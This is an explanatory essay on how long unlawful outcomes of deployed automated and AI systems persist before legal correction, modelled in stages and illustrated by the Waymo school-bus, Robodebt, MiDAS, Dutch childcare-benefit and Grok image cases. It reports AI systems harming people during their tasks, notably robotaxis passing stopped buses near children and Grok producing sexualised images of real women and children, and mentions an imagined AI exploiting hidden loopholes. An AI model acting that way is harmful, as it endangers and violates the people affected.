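# The delay between unlawful outcomes of deployed AI systems and legal correction

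## What is the delay between harm and legal correction made of?

Public agencies and companies use automated systems to decide who receives a benefit, which job applicants get an interview and when a car should brake. These systems, whether they use machine learning or a few fixed rules, can produce unlawful outcomes, and can keep producing the same ones until somebody notices, works out the cause and has the system changed or switched off. The delay between harm and legal correction is the time from the first unlawful outcome to the change or shutdown.

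An imaginary benefits agency buys software that compares what claimants say they earn with what their employers report to the tax office, and cuts a claimant's payment when the figures differ. By law, a one-off payment of back wages does not count as regular income, but on 1 March an update to the software starts counting it. The first resulting cut, made that day, is the *onset*, the moment a deployed system produces its first unlawful outcome of a given kind. On 9 June, 100 days later, an adviser at a charity sees the same odd deduction in a fourth client's letter and rings the agency. This is *detection*, the moment someone who can act on the outcomes, or tell those who can, learns of them. The claimants knew much earlier that their money was short, but most of them could not tell an unlawful cut from a lawful one.

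The agency then spends 60 days finding out whether the fault lies in the employers' returns, its own settings or the update. *Attribution* is complete when the agency has established which system and which organisation caused the outcomes. On 26 November a tribunal rules that the cuts broke the law, which is the *determination*. The agency disables the check on 26 December, day 300. This is the *correction*, meaning the change, suspension or withdrawal that ends the unlawful outcomes. Any *redress*, meaning repayment or compensation to the people harmed, arrives the following summer.

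These steps need not happen in that order. The agency could have disabled the check in June because of the phone call and argued about the law afterwards, or a court could have ordered a halt through an *interim measure*, an order that restricts or stops a system before the final decision in the case. A regulator might also fine the agency in November, and the agency might pay but leave the software running, in which case there would be a determination and a penalty but no correction. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the public response to AI-driven robots into an observational lag (until effects become visible), an institutional lag (until authorities respond) and a distributive lag (until support reaches the people who lose out), and likewise notes that these often come in sequence but need not. Liu's institutional lag can end before any correction,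 though, because opening a formal review is enough to end it, even if the software is still cutting payments.

Several parties are involved. The *provider*, the software firm in the example, develops the system or puts it on the market. The *deployer*, the agency, uses the system in its own work. An *overseer* monitors the system in use and can intervene; this might be a team leader who can suspend automatic cuts. A *regulator* is the public authority that enforces the rules from outside. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. By Liu's reading of the amended text, however, the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027.

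This division of labour is one reason why attribution takes time. Blycha and colleagues list what the law has to settle about each act of an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal without a person approving every step): for whom the agent acted, whether that person had the authority and legal capacity, what rights and obligations follow, whether anyone can enforce them, and who owes how much for any loss. Technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that somebody granted it access, but not who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues are arguing for their own registration system, which gives them a reason to describe existing arrangements unfavourably, but the questions are ordinary ones. Attribution is easier in the benefits agency's case, because its name is on the letters. Even so, the agency may not know what the provider changed on 1 March, and the provider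 may not know that anyone lost money.

### When the rule already exists

Legal scholars use the term *pacing problem* for a different delay, which arises because technology tends to change faster than legislatures and regulators can make rules for it. As a result, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), lawmakers either act early on poor information or do not act. The best AI systems improve from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 fewer than 100 days apart.

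A faster legislature would not have helped with the benefits agency, because its software breaks a clear rule about back wages that was in force before the update. It also would not have helped with the driverless taxis that illegally passed stopped school buses in the United States, since they too broke an existing rule. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) similarly treats better enforcement of existing non-discrimination norms separately from making new ones.

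The pacing problem and slow enforcement overlap in places. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* counts slow court proceedings as part of the pacing problem, along with legislative gridlock and ossified regulation, but slow courts delay the enforcement of old rules as much as new ones. In the Microsoft antitrust case, a US appeals court applied a statute more than a century old, yet remarked in its 2001 ruling that the conduct it was judging was six years old. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the pacing problem as one of legal responses that are often reactive and therefore ineffective, a criticism that applies equally to late enforcement.

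Drafting choices can also move delay from one stage to another. A precise rule, such as a numerical speed limit, lets people know in advance what the law requires, but it goes out of date when technology changes. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed, stays useful for longer but leaves more of the law's content to be settled later. *Law Proofing the Future*, drawing on the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, argues that this makes standards more costly for enforcement authorities to apply. A legislature that responds to the pacing problem with broad standards may therefore lengthen the determination stage of every later case.

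Plenty of harm is lawful, so the delay before legal correction never begins. If parliament had passed a harsh statute that did count back wages as income, the same families would have lost the same money, and a tribunal applying that statute would have had nothing to correct. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects more harm of this sort as AI agents multiply, because a vast number of rapid, small decisions could be destructive together even if each is benign. He cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines a system given all the world's financial information and laws and the goal of maximum legal profit. Schneier guesses that it would find loopholes nobody had thought of, including some that people would never realise it was using. This forecast is worrying, but faster enforcement would do little about lawful harm.

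An outcome can also be unlawful without making the claimant poorer. The agency might cut a payment by the right amount but omit the reasons that the law obliges it to give. In a contested case, nobody may know whether an outcome was unlawful until the case is decided. The onset can then be dated only in hindsight, so any figure for the delay in a case still before the courts is provisional.

### How the wrongs add up

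Suppose that the agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and that 1% of them are unlawful. That is 100 wrongs a day, so 3,000 after 30 days and 30,000 after 300. As a formula:

*H* = *r* × (*T*detection + *T*attribution + *T*determination + *T*correction)

*H* is the number of unlawful outcomes before correction, *r* is the number per day, and each *T* is the number of days that a stage adds before the outcomes stop. For the agency, the stages add up to 100 + 60 + 110 + 30 = 300 days. A stage that runs in parallel with another, or that nobody waits for, adds nothing. If the agency had suspended the check on the day of the phone call, there would have been 10,000 unlawful outcomes. If it had waited only until attribution was complete, there would have been 16,000. The other 14,000 occurred while it waited for the tribunal and then for its own technicians. The sum excludes redress because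 repaying one claimant does not stop the software from cutting the next one's money.

Rates seldom hold still, so the general form is an integral over the *T* days from onset to correction:

*H* = ∫₀ᵀ *r*(*t*) d*t*

If the agency introduces the software gradually, with volume rising linearly from 1,000 decisions a day at onset to 10,000 on day 300, the total number of wrong decisions drops to 16,500. About 440 of those occur in the first 30 days and about 2,900 in the last 30. Saving a day at any stage shortens the interval at its end, when a growing deployment produces the most wrong decisions per day. Partial measures also reduce the total. If volume starts at a constant 10,000 decisions a day, halving it from day 100 onwards cuts the total from 30,000 to 20,000 without stopping the system.

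Engineers who run large online services do nearly the same sum. Google Cloud calculates how long a service is unreliable by adding the time to detect a fault to the time to repair it, and accounting for how often faults occur. Its *Know thy enemy* uses frequency and recovery time to calculate an expected loss for each risk, so that a team can rank them. In the legal version, attribution and determination come between detection and repair, and the process may have to wait for people outside the team.

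A count of wrongs can badly understate the harm, because a claimant whose payment is wrongly cut goes without that money until it is restored. If every wrong affects a new claimant and the agency restores nobody's money before the day of correction, a delay of 30 days leaves claimants short for about 45,000 person-days. Making the delay ten times longer, at 300 days, multiplies that total by a hundred, to about 4.5 million person-days.

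Liu warns that a sector may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while reporting covers only a small share of all deployments. Similarly, an average delay calculated from known cases leaves out every ongoing breach that no one has noticed.

The formula can also be used to compare legal tools. *Ex ante* measures work before the harm and mostly lower *r*. *Ex post* measures respond after it, by shortening the delay or by paying for its effects. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classes licensing and pre-release testing as preventive, and incident reporting and duties to take down content as responsive. Liability has elements of both, since it compensates victims and the threat of it gives companies a reason to take care. In the formula, lowering *r* and shortening the delay by the same factor reduce the number of wrongs equally. If the agency cut the unlawful share from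 1% to 0.1%, there would be 3,000 wrongs after 300 days, the same number as if the share stayed at 1% and the agency corrected the problem within 30 days.

Preventive and responsive rules are less interchangeable in practice. Preventive rules depend on somebody predicting the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and they risk restricting harmless uses too. Responsive rules let a society learn from what went wrong, but as Curl and Rozenshtein stress, victims first bear the harm and then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. That process works worst for people who cannot afford a lawyer and for scattered groups whose individual losses are too small to sue over, and benefit claimants will often be in both positions.

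### One system and 250 officials

An official can misread the back-wages rule too. Suppose each official handles 40 files a day, and it takes 250 officials to do the work of the software. If one of them has the rule wrong, the error reaches at most 40 files a day and stops when the office closes. Claimants whose files went to other officials get the right answer, and anyone who compares the files can see the discrepancy. The software makes the error for every claimant with back wages, including at night and at weekends, so there are no correct decisions to compare with the wrong ones. An office can also make a uniform error, since one bad paragraph in the staff manual can mislead all 250 officials, but with software this is the normal case.

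The copying can extend well beyond one agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many applications across sectors and countries rely on a small number of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Kolt argues that AI agents that write and interpret law could therefore act in highly correlated ways even when they look unrelated, because they share a base model and its quirks. The same reasoning should apply to agents that process claims or screen job applicants, but it is based on the structure of the market, and Kolt does not measure how often such errors coincide. If it does apply, *r* becomes a sum across many deployers, each of whom sees only its own share of the wrongs.

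Some outcomes are irreversible. Repayment restores the money but not the flat that a family lost in the meantime. Curl and Rozenshtein mention physical injury and election interference as irreversible harms, and note that some are also very fast, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a viral deepfake in the last days of a campaign. The formula is of limited use for harms like these, because most of the damage may come with the first outcome, and shortening the delay after it would then prevent little harm.

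Blycha and colleagues argue that people and software also differ in how they learn from the law. A person who is sanctioned remembers it, and others adjust when they hear of it. An AI agent runs as many instances at machine speed, the responsible person is held liable afterwards, and developers do not systematically retrain the model on the legal consequences of its actions. This seems right about the software but leaves out part of how the organisations around it respond. The agency and the provider have budgets, reputations and staff who read judgments, and they can change the code, so legal consequences do reach the software, at the pace those organisations work.

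Once it does, one update can correct every copy of the software overnight, and if the agency has kept good logs, a single query can list everyone the error affected. An office of 250 people could not do either as quickly. Liu warns that improvements in robots could spread through software and platform updates faster than institutions adjust, and the agency's own problem began with an update. A fix also reaches only the copies that receive it. A deployer that has customised the software, or still runs an older version on its own machines, remains in breach until someone there installs the correction.

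## How did the delay unfold when robotaxis illegally passed school buses?

From the start of the school year in August 2025, driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The taxis belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that displays its stop signals. The events are unusually easy to date because Waymo had to file a chronology with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and NHTSA has published much of its correspondence on the matter.

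### A feature meant to keep out of the way of buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced the fault to a feature that stops its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August the company released driverless software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. A car using this method could slow or stop correctly for a stopped school bus, then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side) extended. The feature was older, but Waymo wrote that the behaviour began with the August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

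That would put the onset at 20 August at the earliest, but some of the illegal passes do not fit this account. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases involving Atlanta school buses since May, so at least one probably happened before the new software existed. Waymo also ties only 12 police citations to the fault, while the Austin school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Citations and violations are not quite the same, and the two counts end six days apart, but some cars were probably passing buses for other reasons. So 20 August is the onset of one fault, and the first illegal pass may have come months earlier.

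### From the Atlanta video to the software fix

For about a month, nobody seems to have noticed the pattern in Austin, although the school district had footage of it. The district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers, as Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. It reportedly searched the footage for Waymo cars only after a video from Atlanta drew attention to the problem. The television station WXIA aired that video in September, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In the video, recorded on 22 September, a Waymo car stopped at a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the bus's stop arm.

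Waymo gives the same date, 22 September, for the first event that it later traced to the August software. Its own field monitoring detected that event. This may or may not have been the Atlanta event, since the filing does not name the city and the car it describes slowed to 5 mph, while the Atlanta car stopped. Either way, the earliest date for detection is 22 September, 33 days after the software release.

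NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which lists one incident that the agency had learned of from the news. NHTSA thought it highly likely there had been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. By then Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with their stop arms out. They found the cause and wrote a fix during October, and on 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release it immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled release. Attribution therefore took at most 38 days from the event of 22 September.

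This was quick partly because Waymo is both provider and deployer. It writes the software, owns every affected car and runs the taxi service, so it did not have to ask a supplier what had changed in August. Its engineers could also look for the same behaviour across the fleet.

After validating the fix, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. It had good reason to be careful, because the fault had come from an update to something else. But it could have kept the cars away from school buses while it tested and installed the fix. Waymo knew what was wrong by 30 October at the latest, and for up to 18 days it kept running cars that still had the fault.

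By 17 November, no court or authority had ruled that Waymo had broken the law. Police had issued citations, but a citation is an accusation that the recipient can contest. Waymo changed the software without waiting for a ruling, so the determination stage added nothing to the delay up to that date.

### The request to stay off the roads

On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), which reported 19 known violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that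 Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

The district concluded too quickly from the five later violations that the update did not work, since some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. If so, the reassurance of 5 November was premature, and the district could not tell which cars were still running the old software. Violations after 17 November, when Waymo says it completed the update, are stronger evidence against the fix. In December, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials had identified at least three.

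Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating", the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN (Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). Complying would have meant suspending service for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo could also point out that none of these events had involved a collision. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer as believing that the updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses.

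NHTSA knew about the demand. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of its defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall, but she did not tell the company to stop (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

Public pressure then grew. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) reports that the district released its videos on 1 December, after the 20th citation of the school year. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day, and the company announced it on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to go in for repair because, by Waymo's account, all had received the new software at least 23 days before the filing. The recall was a formal declaration to the regulator that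 the cars had a safety defect, with a description of the remedy. It came too late to speed up the update, but it gave NHTSA a stated remedy and a completion date to check later events against.

The district also tried to help with the engineering by lending Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers in early December. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport services, told Ekbatani that there were two or three more violations after the test. By mid-January the district's total was 24 violations, five more than in its letter. If Waymo had accepted the district's demand of 20 November, it would have prevented any of those five that happened during the restricted hours.

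### The remote assistant's answer

At least one of them fell within those hours. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on a road with two through-lanes each way. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out while students boarded. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes safety recommendations, used video to reconstruct the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

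The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus from behind. The car's software sent a prompt to a remote assistant, a person who can advise a driverless car from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Before the assistant answered, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash. The NTSB account is preliminary and does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

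This failure differs from the one Waymo described in its recall. The August software made a car set off because it calculated that it was in the way of the bus. On 12 January, the car stayed still until a person gave it the wrong information. According to Waymo's recall filing, the November update dealt with the car's own priorities and other aspects of its behaviour around buses. The filing does not mention remote assistance. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It wanted to know what part remote assistants played around stopped school buses, and what criteria they or the software could use to decide that a car might proceed.

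The event of 12 January also makes it harder to say when the delay ended, because one can group unlawful outcomes by the rule they break or by their cause. If one groups them by rule, the event belongs to the same series as those of the previous autumn, and the delay was still running. If one groups them by cause, the first delay may have ended on 17 November, and the wrong answer from Michigan is part of a new one. Engineers need to know the cause to write the right fix, but the rule is the better measure of how long unlawful outcomes lasted, because the cause makes no difference to a child at the bus stop.

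Two days after the January event, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. By then the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026), though the district gave Ekbatani a total of 24.

### Were the cars worse than human drivers?

Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and illegal passing is common in Austin. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that the district used to have 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year. The number has fallen to just over 7,000 since the district installed the cameras and citations began. He attributes the drop to fewer repeat offenders. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would account for about 54 in a 36-week school year, less than 1% of the current total.

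That share doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than others at stopping for buses, because there are far fewer of them. The comparison requires the number of times that Waymo's cars and everyone else's came upon a stopped school bus. If Waymo's cars accounted for 0.1% of those encounters, they broke the law nearly eight times as often per encounter as other drivers, but if they accounted for 5%, their rate was about a seventh of everyone else's. NHTSA asked Waymo on 3 December for the number of stopped school buses that each of its cars had encountered. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates, so readers cannot check the company's claim that its updated cars do better.

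Waymo's general safety record does not settle this either. The company reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that independent analyses support its claim to be safer. But a car can be very good at avoiding collisions and still drive past a stop arm. A low rate would be a reason to worry less about the danger while Waymo worked on the software, and perhaps to judge the district's demand excessive, but it would not make any of the passes lawful.

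The two kinds of violation also need different corrections. The district's 7,000 passes come from many drivers, and a citation may change the behaviour of the driver who receives it. Waymo's passes come from one company's software and the people who support it, so its twenty citations were in effect repeated notices of the same few problems.

### The recall query and the length of each stage

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the date Waymo gave for completing the update, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy in an earlier recall, in this case the update, was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in its first evaluation had occurred after 17 November 2025, and the agency also wants to establish what caused the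 later incidents. A recall query is not a finding that the remedy failed or that Waymo broke the law.

"A majority" is also hard to interpret without a total, which NHTSA has kept confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a report on a small news site whose writers read the filing. There may have been more school days after the update than between the August release and the update. More people were also watching Waymo's cars around buses by then. And NHTSA's request of December 2025 defined incidents broadly enough to include any alleged case of passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm, so some of them may not have been violations. The figure therefore does not show that the cars got worse, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the November update ended the problem.

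Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is some evidence that the illegal passes stopped or became much rarer, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a pass leads to a citation only if a camera records it or a police officer sees it. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reports that Waymo also favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driverless software that changes over time.

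The stage lengths depend on which end date is right. The table counts from the August release and treats 30 October, when Waymo decided to send out the fix, as the end of attribution.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Onset to detection | 20 August to 22 September 2025 | 33 |
| Detection to attribution | 22 September to 30 October 2025 | at most 38 |
| Attribution to correction, by Waymo's date for the remedy | 30 October to 17 November 2025 | 18 |
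| Attribution to correction, if the passes ended in March 2026 | 30 October 2025 to March 2026 | 122 to 152 |
| Determination | none by 6 November 2026 | not complete |

By Waymo's dates, the whole delay was 89 days, and attribution was the longest stage by a small margin. But Waymo's engineers found the cause before 30 October, so detection may have taken longer than attribution. Counting from Atlanta in May, detection took between 114 and 144 days and was clearly the longest stage by Waymo's dates.

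Correction was probably the longest stage in Austin, however. The district recorded violations until at least mid-January, and NHTSA places most of its incidents after the update. If the passes ended in March, correction took roughly four to five months, compared with a little over two months for everything before it. Most of the correction stage came after Waymo had told the district, and later NHTSA, that its cars had the necessary software. This stage could prove longer if NHTSA finds illegal passes after March. The agency's list of investigations, which runs to 19 November 2026, shows the query as still open, with no recorded activity since the day it began.

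## How long has correction taken in other documented cases?

Waymo changed its software within three months, according to the dates it gave, without waiting for a ruling. In other well-known cases, officials knew about the problem for years before they stopped the system, or the system did most of its damage within days. The Australian and Michigan cases below involved simple automation. The Dutch benefits office used a statistical model trained on past cases, and the most recent events involve a chatbot and AI agents.

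### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, began using tax records to look for people it had overpaid, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. The software divided a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the figures differed, the person received a letter asking them to disprove the debt or pay it, as the Australian legal magazine LSJ explains in its account of the later royal commission into the scheme.

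A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, which an annual average cannot show. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the software wrongly counts thirteen fortnights of undeclared income, and the person appears to owe money. Officials had used averages before, but rarely, and usually with the person's agreement and alongside other evidence.

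In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging of this kind "did not accord with legislation". The royal commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice to Human Services at the time, but the department repeatedly raised the need for a change in the law in January and February 2015. Human Services also told its own minister in January that such a change might be necessary. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a document that mentioned the same possibility. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out both the averaging and the legal difficulty, and the commission found it misleading.

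In 2014, lawyers told one department that the scheme's debts would be unlawful, which the government conceded in court five years later. The advice came too early to count as detection, but anyone who had read it should have expected the first unlawful debts.

In the small 2015 pilot, officials still worked through the cases themselves. In 2016 the department introduced an automated online version, which was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by the weeks before Christmas. Complaints followed quickly, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. According to the royal commission, officials from both departments tried to mislead and impede it. The Ombudsman's findings did not address whether the scheme was legal, but the scheme's defenders cited them as an independent endorsement.

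On 8 March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual government decisions, explicitly found income averaging unlawful. It had already questioned the method in other cases. The decision settled only one person's debt. The departments did not properly examine the tribunal's decisions or take the issue further, and the software kept averaging other people's incomes.

Most of the scheme's reviews of welfare recipients came after these warnings. A footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, under two later versions of the programme. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after it had become apparent, in the royal commission's view, that the scheme was probably illegal. Not every review led to a debt, so the share of unlawful debts raised after that point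 could be different, but the delay clearly caused a lot of harm.

The government changed course only when a case reached the Federal Court. In November 2019 it told staff to stop raising debts from averages alone, and on 27 November it conceded that the debt of Deanna Amato, a former student, was unlawful. The court made its orders by consent, so the government never had to defend the method at trial. The scheme ended in mid-2020. The concession came more than two and a half years after the tribunal's ruling and about five years after the first legal advice.

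The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet attributes the scheme's end to the court case and rejects former ministers' claim that they stopped it when they learned of the problems. The ministers who signed the department's response belonged to the rival party and had an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the dates, since the government had notice of the problems from early 2015.

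Redress took longer still. Victims filed a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later. The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* puts the settlement at A$751 million in repaid debts and A$112 million in interest, while LSJ gives more than A$720 million in repayments for about 430,000 debts. After the royal commission reported, claimants appealed against the settlement with new claims. In September 2025, about ten years after the pilot, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

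### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used similar arithmetic. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. The software could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly across its weeks, so that someone who had worked for only part of the quarter seemed to have been paid while claiming benefits. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer in time, the software could record a finding of fraud. The agency could then charge a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount and collect it from wages and tax refunds.

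Michigan's MiDAS was also simple automation, but its decisions were harsher than those of Australia's Robodebt. Both systems claimed that people owed money, and MiDAS's fraud findings also accused them of lying.

Lawyers for claimants noticed a surge in fraud accusations, and in April 2015 the United Auto Workers union and several claimants sued the agency in federal court. The agency stopped fully automated fraud findings that August, about 22 months after onset but only four months after the lawsuit. This was quick compared with Robodebt. But claimants had been appealing individual findings since long before the lawsuit, and each appeal could have shown the agency that something was wrong.

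The agency then reviewed its past decisions and reversed 93% of an initial batch of about 22,000 automated findings. In a larger review, which it reported in 2017, it reversed 85% of about 40,000 automated findings. It also reversed 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an official had played some part. The lower rate suggests that human involvement helped, but the software had not assigned cases to officials at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases they saw.

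The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017. Compensation for the wider damage came only through a separate class action, which claimants had started in 2015. The state argued first that they had sued too late, and then that they could not claim damages from it for a breach of the state constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court decided that they could. The state settled for $20 million that October, seven years after it had stopped the automated findings. Because it settled, no court held a trial on whether MiDAS had violated the claimants' rights, and the best evidence of the errors remains the agency's own review.

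### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office started using a risk model for childcare benefit in 2013. The model learned from past applications to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. An official then examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International criticised the design in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), partly because the official was not told why the model had given an application a high score.

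One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and had used applicants' nationality when looking for organised fraud. According to the regulator, the benefits office had stopped using nationality to score applications in October 2018, almost two years before the regulator reached its conclusion. The office kept using the model without this factor until 2020.

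The model was only one part of the larger scandal. The benefits office demanded back whole years of childcare benefit from parents who had made small mistakes or could not prove that they had paid their share of the costs. Officials ran many of the fraud investigations themselves, and the courts upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. A high score from the model could expose a family to this treatment, but later reports have not established how many of the victims were affected because of the model. Removing nationality from the model in 2018 could not end the harm that had other causes.

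Officials were warned in this case too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo concluding that the office had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. That August, the National Ombudsman also called for compensation in a report on the same group, more than 200 families whose benefits the office had stopped. Parents were still fighting the demands in 2019, and the memo became public only in 2020.

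The government offered victims €30,000 each in December 2020 and resigned over the affair the following month. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The data protection authority fined the tax authority twice, with both fines paid from one part of the Dutch state to another. The first, €2.75 million in December 2021, came more than three years after the benefits office had stopped using nationality in the scores. The second, €3.7 million in April 2022, was for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

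### Grok's images of real people

The Australian and Dutch systems took years to produce their totals, but in the winter of 2025–26 the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images faster than any regulator could open a case. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, and has an account on his social media platform X. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photos, according to an Independent article republished by Newswav. Users could post a photo of a woman or child and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would publish the result in reply.

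The number of images increased sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. For their New York Times investigation, they used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to classify those images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, an average of 200,000 a day.

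The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated a higher figure for 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images in the group's random sample were sexualised. Scaled up to an estimated 4.6 million images, this gives about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or 273,000 a day. The figure is higher partly because the group counted images of men and children as well as women.

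Neither total is a count of unlawful images, because the group's definition includes people in swimwear and an image's appearance cannot establish whether the people shown had consented. The group's estimate for children is more serious but less precise. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000. Because that number is so small, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance, even if the group classified every image correctly.

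Detection and attribution took almost no time. Grok published the images under its own name on a public platform, and victims complained to it there within days. On 8 January, ten days after the launch, X limited image creation to users who paid for certain features, which reduced the volume considerably. It added restrictions on undressing real people on 14 January. But Grok had posted most of the images behind these estimates in the first 11 days. At The New York Times' average rate, it posted as many sexualised images of women in little more than two days as there were debts for Australia to repay. These are very different harms, but the comparison shows how little time there was for a legal procedure.

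The restrictions did not end the problem entirely. Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that Grok's account had mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters journalists also got Grok to generate sexualised images after telling it that the people shown had not consented. The volume of images fell steeply in January, but there is no equally clear date for a complete correction.

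Regulators acted quickly at first. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun inquiries by 22 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Both investigations began after X's first restriction.

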